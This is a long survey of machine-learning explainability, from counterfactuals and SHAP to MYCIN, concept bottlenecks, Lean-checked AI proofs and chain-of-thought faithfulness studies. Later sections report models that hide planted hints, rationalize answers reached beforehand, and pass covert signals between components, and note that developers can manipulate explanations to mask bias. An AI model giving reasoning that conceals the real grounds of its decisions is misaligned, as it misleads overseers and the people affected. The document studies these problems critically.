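Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, considered using counterfactual explanations to understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. In its basic form, the method tries altered versions, x′, of the original file, x. It discards those the program would still refuse, keeping only files with f(x′) < 0.45, and reports the one with the smallest distance d(x, x′).

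Under Program A, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved her if her debts had been small. Under Program B, she would have needed both smaller debts and a higher income.

The statement about Program A also comes close to meeting McCain's test for basing, because the bank changed only the debt and the decision reversed. However, the test can miss influences. Under Program B, clearing the debt cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.5 but does not change the decision, because her income alone is enough for a refusal.

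A counterfactual also omits much of how a program decides. A program that ignored income and refused everyone with high debt could produce the same sentence as Program A. The "smallest" change is undefined until someone decides how to compare a change in income with a change in debt. Under Program A, a higher income would have reversed the decision too, so the explanation the applicant receives depends on that comparison. A change the bank counts as small might be impossible for her to make.

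### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

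The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a program that classified news stories, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words held the same position in both lists. The methods also disagreed about a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on data about criminal defendants. Ten of the 15 pairs sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, in which inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs.

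On images, agreement between the methods depended on what they counted as a feature. LIME and the version of SHAP used both scored patches of an image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

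Two methods can disagree without either having failed, because they measure different things. For Program A, LIME gave income a weight of 0.37 and SHAP gave it 0.3, and both calculations were correct. But a bank cannot present either number simply as how much her income mattered, and if it has both, it could choose the one that suits it. Developers can also manipulate post-hoc explanations so that a biased program appears to rely on acceptable inputs.

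*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by changing the program instead of the explanations. It lets developers control, during training, how much explanations of the program disagree. Greater agreement would be reassuring if it came from a simpler program, but agreement alone is weak evidence. When LIME weights all four copies equally, it agrees exactly with the Shapley values for Program A, yet neither method shows that the program adds so much for the combination.

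### Why attributions can mislead

Programs A and B illustrate a more general difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the program's output and its average output over a baseline set of cases. It is linear if, when a program only adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

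Suppose someone uses an attribution to choose between two hypotheses about how a program behaves near a particular case, for example that a slightly higher income would lower the refusal score, or that it would raise it. The theorem concerns two probabilities. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of switching to the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable program. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

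specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

A program whose only input is debt shows why. Completeness requires the attribution for debt to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If her score is average, the attribution is zero, even if a small repayment would greatly improve her score. The proof extends this to programs with more inputs. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some program has both, because its behaviour on cases far from hers can be chosen to produce that attribution.

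The theorem applies to families of programs that are flexible enough, such as neural networks of reasonable complexity, and to inputs that can take more than a few values. Each input in the loan example has only two values, so the example illustrates the result but is not an instance of it. The theorem is also a worst-case result, which proves that misleading programs exist but does not show whether banks use them.

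Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on real data. They used five tabular datasets, one about credit approvals, and three sets of images, and trained ten networks on each. They checked whether the attributions could identify which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

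The researchers recommend choosing a precise question and then running the program repeatedly to answer it. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time and would never report one falsely. A bank that owns its program could run these tests, but an applicant could not.

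Another remedy is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that scoring them in groups can succeed. A similar report on Program A could list 0.1 for low income, 0.2 for high debt and a further 0.4 for the combination. The score for the combination would be zero for Program B, so the applicant could tell the two programs apart.

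With many inputs, though, the number of possible groups becomes enormous, and a complete list would be no easier to understand than the program. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that finding explanations that are both concise and strictly faithful is typically NP-hard or worse. This means no known procedure can find them efficiently for every large program.

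### Can an approximate explanation give knowledge?

Some critics, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, conclude that important decisions require programs that people can understand directly. Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that useful explanations are often inexact. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez distinguishes explanation from understanding. Philosophers of science traditionally require explanations to be true, but people can gain understanding from idealised models that are literally false. Páez thinks researchers should aim for understanding, because explanations that meet the traditional standard are usually unavailable for the individual decisions of opaque programs.

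Oh applies a similar view to science, and argues that approximate explanations can produce knowledge if researchers state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. The main example is Klein and colleagues' study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Post-hoc explanations of their best program indicated that it relied less than expected on the cells that produce insulin. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, in an analysis that accounted for age, sex and body mass index.

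The example supports the claim that post-hoc explanations can lead to knowledge. But the measurements justified the finding, and they would have done so equally well if the idea had come from a lucky guess. A bank could use SHAP in the same way. If the attributions suggested that debt mattered, the bank could check repayment records to see whether indebted people default more often, and the results might help justify its lending rule. They would not show that the program had refused this applicant because of her debt. Oh does not claim otherwise, since the argument concerns scientific uses of machine learning and leaves ethical questions aside.

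Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends post-hoc explanations of machine decisions about people. When a city council bans tall buildings, the public wants to know the two or three considerations that weighed with most members, such as protecting parks, not what happened in their brains. Zerilli argues that if such accounts are good enough for assessing human decisions, they should normally be good enough for assessing machine decisions. They need to be short enough for people to understand and accurate enough to predict what the system would do with other inputs. These predictions let people test the explanation. For example, if the council acted to protect parks, it should allow a tower that doesn't threaten any.

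This answers the complaint that post-hoc explanations do not describe how the model works internally, but many methods still produce explanations that do not help people predict what the model will do. An applicant told "income 0.3, debt 0.4" cannot predict what would happen if she cleared her debt, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was often little better than guessing at similar questions. Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation when the short one does not let them predict reliably.

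The test also has to include cases where only one input is changed, because an account of what a decision rested on should hold in those cases as well as in the usual ones. Zerilli considers an explanation that cites race for a program that actually uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race. He calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the program's scores. It would predict them for ordinary cases, but changing only the race in a file would not change the score.

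### Whether it amounts to a justification

Zerilli acknowledges that even an explanation that passes these tests does not justify the decision, because a good decision must also be reasonable by the standards of its field. He discusses an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had explained with LIME. It distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. A person can use this explanation to reject the classification only because they already know that snow has nothing to do with being a wolf. They would need the same kind of knowledge to support an explanation that cited the shape of the muzzle.

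Babic and colleagues go further and deny that LIME and SHAP provide reasons of either kind. Both methods fit a simpler model to the output afterwards, so they do not supply motivating reasons. Nor do they supply good normative reasons, because fitting a model is a technical process that does not reliably track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME only rationalises decisions, since the same program would give a second applicant different weights.

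The argument about normative reasons is convincing, but the one about motivating reasons is too sweeping. Explanations that give a factor different weights for different people may be accurate, since debt can affect one person's score more than another's. A bank can also investigate the program's nearest equivalent to a motivating reason by changing one input at a time. An explanation that agrees with those tests is good evidence of what the refusal was based on, even though the bank obtained it afterwards.

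If Program A's score falls to 0.3 when the bank removes the applicant's debts from her file, the bank knows that the refusal depended on them. The bank must still argue that someone with her income and those debts should not have the loan. Its staff would have to make that argument, and the program would have refused her whether or not they could.

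## Systems whose reasons are part of the decision

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, so it can misdescribe the program. Some systems leave less room for this error because they display the same steps they use to decide. The oldest are rule-based expert systems, which apply "if-then" rules that programmers write with the help of specialists. A bank's expert system might contain the rule "if income is low and debts are high, refuse", and could print that rule in response to our applicant's question.

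### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could do so, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. It recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried.

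*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands that used this record. WHY showed the goal a question served, and HOW showed what had established a conclusion. In their example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. A doctor who types WHY learns that the answer will help determine the organism's category. MYCIN has already established the organism's shape, its reaction to a standard stain and its need for oxygen. If the infection also began outside the hospital, rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism. When asked HOW it established the oxygen result, the program cites rule 27. For the stain result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor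 had answered.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful in a way that LIME's weights are not, because MYCIN printed the rules it was applying. Deleting rule 37 would have changed what the program could conclude. On the causal account of basing, its conclusions were therefore based on its rules, though this does not show that the rules were good.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. As Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

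Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, supplies the steps missing from MYCIN's rule against giving children tetracycline. The drug accumulates in a child's growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which is undesirable, so doctors should avoid it. MYCIN had only the child's age and the instruction, and could follow the rule perfectly without the steps between them.

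In Toulmin's terms, the rule is a warrant and the medical facts are its backing. WHY gave doctors the warrant, which is more than a list of influential inputs would give them, but it could not give them the backing. Clancey found other gaps. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order of its questions. Its certainty numbers also mixed how strongly the evidence pointed to a disease with how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment. If a bank combined the chance of default and the cost of default in one number, an applicant would find it hard to dispute either.

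Clancey reports that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. He also points out that an explanation can always go deeper, in this case into the chemistry of bone. People usually stop at something they already accept, such as that nobody wants black teeth. But a satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose, although research had discredited that explanation.

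In his retrospective, Clancey is more cautious about what such grounds achieve. He had once thought they objectively documented why a rule was correct, but by 1993 he called them design rationales, which help people see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it. The retrospective gives the age limit as 7 instead of 8, and the argument about teeth doesn't support one number over the other. A bank would have the same difficulty justifying its definition of "high" debt.

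### A program that keeps its grounds

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares expert systems to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows try a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The program could not answer some of their questions, which were about why its advice was reasonable. When asked why it needed a patient's calcium level, it reported only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was part of checking sensitivities, which was part of beginning therapy.

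The simplest remedy would have been to attach a written justification to each part of the program. Swartout rejected this because programmers can change the code without changing the text, and the two may stop matching. Instead, he built XPLAIN, which writes the advisory program itself and records how it did so:

1. People supply a domain model, which contains medical facts. For example, digitalis, low potassium and high calcium all increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.
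2. They also supply domain principles, which are general methods. One says that if a drug and some other condition contribute to the same danger, a patient with that condition should get less of the drug.
3. XPLAIN starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into more specific goals, such as anticipating toxicity.
4. For each goal, it selects a principle and searches the domain model for facts that fit. Low potassium and high calcium both fit the principle about danger, so it writes instructions to check for each and reduce the dose.
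5. It saves the principle and the facts behind each instruction.

A doctor who asked the new program why it needed the potassium level would learn that low potassium and digitalis both increase a tendency that may lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The doctor would also learn that this is why the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

The finished program can calculate a dose without these grounds, but XPLAIN would not have written the potassium instruction if the domain model had lacked the fact about potassium. The dose therefore depends indirectly on the grounds for that instruction, which makes it closer to a justified decision than anything MYCIN could produce.

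Requiring grounds also exposed a mistake. The old program reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, because it treated the disease as another cause of sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not meet the conditions of XPLAIN's principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, which called for a different adjustment. Someone who read only the old instruction to multiply the dose by 0.67 would have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

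XPLAIN could justify its decisions only with knowledge that people gave it. When it needed numerical weights, it asked the developer for them, so its record traced those numbers to a person instead of a medical fact. Swartout also considered working backwards from a finished program to the reasons behind it, but concluded that this would take just as much medical knowledge and that the result could be ambiguous. Working backwards is even harder for a program trained on examples, because nobody derived it from principles.

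### Learned rules that people can read

A program that learns from examples can still be readable. One such program is a scoring rule, which gives each of a short list of facts a small whole number of points, set during training, and compares the total with a threshold. The bank could replace Program A with a rule that gives one point for low income and one for high debt, and refuses anyone with two points. This rule makes the same decision as Program A for all four kinds of applicant. Changing the threshold to one would reproduce Program B's decisions. A reader can tell the two rules apart by their thresholds, even though the two programs had identical Shapley values.

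A sparse decision tree is similarly readable. It asks a few yes-or-no questions, and the answers lead to a decision.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong about some cases, since one that was always right would make the original program unnecessary. She also denies that a model generally has to be complex to be accurate when its inputs are meaningful facts, such as those in a loan file. One of her example models predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a much more complicated commercial program that American courts have used.

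The example supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, but it also shows that readable rules are not necessarily justified. A judge can see exactly what these rules do and may still object that being a young man is not a proper ground for detaining anyone. Clancey's complaint is stronger here than it was for the tetracycline rule, whose author could at least have looked up the medical grounds. The arrest rules came from a search through old records, and their only support is that they fitted those records.

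Finding a good small model can also be difficult. With 20 yes-or-no facts to choose from, there are about 758 million possible trees with three different questions per applicant, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ with four. Search programs can rule out many trees without examining them, but the number still grows very quickly. For photographs and long documents, a small model may also fail to justify its decisions. A short rule about the brightness of three pixels would be readable, but it would give nobody a reason to accept the result.

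### Concepts between the input and the decision

Concept bottleneck models are designed to give readable reasons for decisions based on such inputs. Suppose the bank's program reads a year of bank statements. One network estimates whether each of several concepts applies, such as "irregular income" or "spends more than she earns". A second, usually simpler model makes the decision from those estimates alone. If a loan officer sees that the program has counted a transfer between the applicant's own accounts as spending, he can correct the estimate and check whether the program still refuses the loan.

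*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must base its decisions on a set of named concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network misidentified about 18% of the birds. A model that first predicted 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and then chose a species from those predictions alone misidentified about 20% when the researchers trained the two stages together and 24% when they trained them separately. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, relying on concepts did not reduce accuracy.

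The estimates can carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that, among applicants who overspend equally, the first network gives those from one postcode 0.81 for "spends more than she earns" and those from another 0.84. Both numbers seem to mean "probably yes", but if the second model refuses applicants who score 0.83 or higher, the postcode decides the outcome. Training the two stages together can encourage leakage, because it rewards the first network for passing on anything that improves the final prediction. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), by Mahinpei and colleagues, demonstrated leakage of this general kind.

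Rounding every estimate to "yes" or "no" would close this channel, but it would also discard real differences in how certain the evidence is, which may make the decisions less accurate. Rounding does not help if the first network learns to mark people from certain postcodes as overspending whether or not they do. To detect this, the bank would have to compare the concepts with the bank statements, as well as check that the decision follows from the concepts.

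### Deciding from a selected passage

When the input is text, the intermediate step can be a quotation from it. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) describes a method by Lei and colleagues that extracts phrases sufficient to predict the same output as the whole text. One part of the program reads the whole text and selects the phrases, and another part predicts from those phrases alone. If our applicant sent a long letter about her finances, the first part might select "I have missed three payments since March", and the second might refuse her because of it.

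This guarantees more than highlighting words afterwards does, because the predictor never receives the rest of the letter. But the selector reads the whole letter, and its choice of words can encode information about the rest. It could pass on the word "the" whenever the whole letter suggested a default, and "and" whenever it did not. If the bank trained both parts together to get the right answer, the predictor could learn this code. The program would then be accurate, but "the" would not be a reason for the refusal, even though it was the only word the predictor had read.

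Requiring longer, coherent passages makes crude codes less likely, although the choice between two ordinary sentences can still signal the answer. Training the predictor separately makes it harder for the parts to develop a code. With either change, the method can lose accuracy when the evidence is scattered, for example when the applicant mentions missed payments in her first paragraph and her new, better-paid job in the last.

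### Proofs that anyone can check

Some outputs come with a justification that people can check without knowing anything about the system that produced them. Formal proofs are the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks that every step follows.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two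 other manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one had been verified in Lean.

A proof that passes Lean's check supports its theorem whether the model reasoned its way to the proof or tried thousands of arguments until one worked. In an earlier OpenAI release, of ten results in August, the model found the solutions, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions, according to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Those proofs came after the decision, as a LIME explanation does. This does not weaken them, because they are offered as evidence for the theorem rather than as an account of how the model reached it. OpenAI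 separately released the model's narration of its thinking, which Lean cannot check.

In the terms used for the two jurors, the proof makes propositional justification for the theorem available to everyone. A mathematician who accepts the theorem because of the proof also has doxastic justification. It is still an open question whether the model's own answer rested on that proof, but anyone can use the theorem without settling it.

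Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on unsolved problems, notes that a successful check is reassuring only if the problem was translated correctly into Lean. The written argument can also differ from the checked one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The team found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check does not support the argument in the paper.

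A correct proof does not guarantee understanding either. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Someone in that position could know from a Lean check that the result is true without understanding why.

Much less of this is possible in lending, where a computer could verify that a refusal follows from the figures in the applicant's file and the bank's written rules, but not that the figures are correct or the rules are fair.

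A citation is a looser kind of checkable justification. If a language model cites a regulation as limiting lending to people with the applicant's level of debt, she can check whether the regulation exists, matches the model's description, is still in force and applies to her loan. These checks take judgement, and sources go out of date, as one did in a manuscript that OpenAI had to correct. A citation that passes these checks supports the claim even if the model wrote the claim first and searched for a source later.

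### Why a tool call is not evidence

Many language models now work as agents, meaning they can call tools such as databases, calculators and other programs. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common software for building agents treats whatever a tool returns as an observation. Suppose the bank's agent tentatively predicts that the applicant will default. It calls a tool named "risk assessor", which sends her details to another language model and returns "high risk". The agent then cites this result as a finding that supports refusing her, although it is still a guess, based on no new information about her finances.

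Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a step strengthens the support for a claim only if it adds new observations or applies rules that someone has independently validated. They sort tools accordingly. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, provides information about the world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims, which the agent should not record as observations. Lean, which is not on their list, meets their standard because it applies validated rules, so a model that submits its own proof to Lean gains real support.

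The paper also offers a theorem that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions: the software treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and model-written claims can affect how much confidence the system places in other claims. One model's claim can then raise the system's confidence in another model's claim without any outside check. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper reports no experiments on how often real agents go wrong in this way.

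Its claim that a better model would not help is too strong. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%. If the second model always repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 90%. A second model's opinion can therefore be evidence, but only if someone has tested how accurate it is and how far its errors overlap with the first model's, which the tool call does not do.

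Classifying the tools is also not enough, because a database can store guesses. If a program entered "high risk" in the applicant's file last year and the agent retrieves it today, Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme would count the query as an observation. The bank would need to know where the entry came from before using it against her.

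## Whether written reasoning leads to the answer

A chain of thought seems to have an advantage over a LIME explanation or a citation found later, because the model writes it before the answer. A language model computes each new token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Suppose the bank gives the model an applicant's file and asks for a decision. It writes "Her debts come to 70% of her income", then "She could not keep up the repayments", then "Refuse". The first two sentences are part of its input when it computes "Refuse", so they could cause the decision, as reasons must on the causal account of basing.

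But the file is also part of the input, so the model can compute its decision from the file without using the sentences. It may even reach the decision before it writes them. The network converts the file into a long series of numbers, called activations, which may already make "refuse" the more likely answer when the first sentence begins. If they do so because of her postcode, the sentences about debt are a rationalization, even though they come before the decision. Training does little to prevent this. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, developers judge a chain of thought by the answer it ends in, and a model can reach that answer without using the chain of thought.

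Developers sometimes produce rationalizations deliberately. To create training material, they show a model a question together with its answer and have it write the reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer steers such text. At each token they took the difference

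H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and then averaged over the whole text. A large average means that the text is much easier to predict for someone who knows the answer. When the researchers told a model to conceal the answer while reasoning, its text shared fewer words with the answer, but the average rose. Someone who looks for signs of a foregone conclusion in the wording could easily miss one.

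Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other biasing features of a prompt changed models' answers without being mentioned in their chains of thought, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the chains of thought of Claude models, and found that how much the answers depended on them varied considerably by task. Later researchers have extended both experiments and added two that use the network's activations. In one, they read the answer from the activations before the reasoning steps appear. In the other, they alter the activations to see whether the text changes accordingly.

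### Planting a hint

In the hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering.

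Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models switched to a hinted wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

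A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the information. The gap could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who received only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

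How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured with one type may therefore not predict the rate for another well, and none of these rates covers influences that nobody planted, such as a postcode.

If a hint changed the answer and the text does not mention it, the text has left out a cause, though the reasons it gives may also have contributed. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The note might lead the model to write at length about her debts and skip her steady job, and the refusal might then follow from that one-sided argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning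 a hint, and in this example the written steps would have produced the decision. But the applicant could object that the same debts would not have led to a refusal without the note.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

Researchers also have to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first was a search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then had a panel of three language models check whatever it missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found an acknowledgment.

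| | Keywords | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| Hints that invite the model to agree with someone | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the panel's count but seventh by Claude's, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Much of the disagreement is about texts that mention a hint without giving it as a reason. For example, a model might write "The manager expects a refusal, but I should look at the figures", then discuss the applicant's debts and refuse her. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reasons may not. For hints that invite agreement, the panel counted 883 cases that Claude rejected, and Claude counted two that the panel rejected.

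The stricter standard is closer to what basing requires, because a reason can come up without affecting the decision. Claude saw only the text, though, so it could judge whether the text presented the hint as a reason but could not check how the model had used it. Published rates are also hard to compare. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, far below all three of Young's figures, but the two studies used different prompts, versions of the model and judges.

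### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Changing the written steps tests whether the answer depends on them, without any need to interpret what they mention. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a behaviour was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers replaced the reasoning before correct answers with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of these answers changed.

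They also replaced the reasoning with a misleading argument for the opposite answer. Every model then changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, a task on which deleting the reasoning had changed no more than a fifth. A model that can answer without its reasoning may therefore still change its answer when given different reasoning, an effect that deletion alone doesn't test.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered a single step in a model's written reasoning, such as by changing a number or ruling out the correct option. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. The model could carry on as if the step had been correct, point out the error and recover, or follow the error to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three models followed the error, with their ordinary accuracy on each task in brackets.

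| Model | School arithmetic | MMLU | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Within each row, the model followed errors more often on the tasks it found harder. The DeepSeek model fits this pattern, since it was more accurate on MMLU than on arithmetic and followed fewer errors there. Jia and Mu treat it as a partial exception because it followed fewer errors on MMLU. It also followed fewer errors than the other models overall, probably because developers had trained it on the output of a reasoning model that often checks its own work.

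The type of alteration does not explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma followed 3.9% of the errors in school arithmetic and 64.5% in harder, multi-step arithmetic. But the figures for the hard puzzles are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found a rate of 24%, where the automatic labels gave 44%. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates for MMLU (15%) and school arithmetic (0%).

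If a model follows an altered step, the written text can determine its answer. A correct answer after an incorrect step is harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites such answers as a sign that models use computations they have not written down. The model could also have corrected the error, as a careful reasoner would correct a false figure in her notes.

Suppose that, in the loan case, someone changes "Her debts are £18,000" to "Her debts are £1,800" in the model's reasoning, and the model still refuses the loan. The sentence evidently did not determine the decision, but her debts may have, because the file still gives the correct figure. To find out whether the refusal rested on her debts, the bank would have to change the figure in the file as well.

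### Reading the answer before the steps

If a model settles its answer in advance, researchers may be able to find it in the activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, on 500 practice questions for each task. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

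w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, and a higher score predicts "yes". A tool that predicts something from activations is called a probe.

The researchers judged each probe by the chance that it would score a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, which is 50% for guessing. This chance was at least 98% for anachronisms and social behaviour, between 81% and 96% for sport, and only 69% to 88% for logical deduction. Reasoning also helped the models most on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B, for example, was right 65.4% of the time without reasoning and 89.6% with it.

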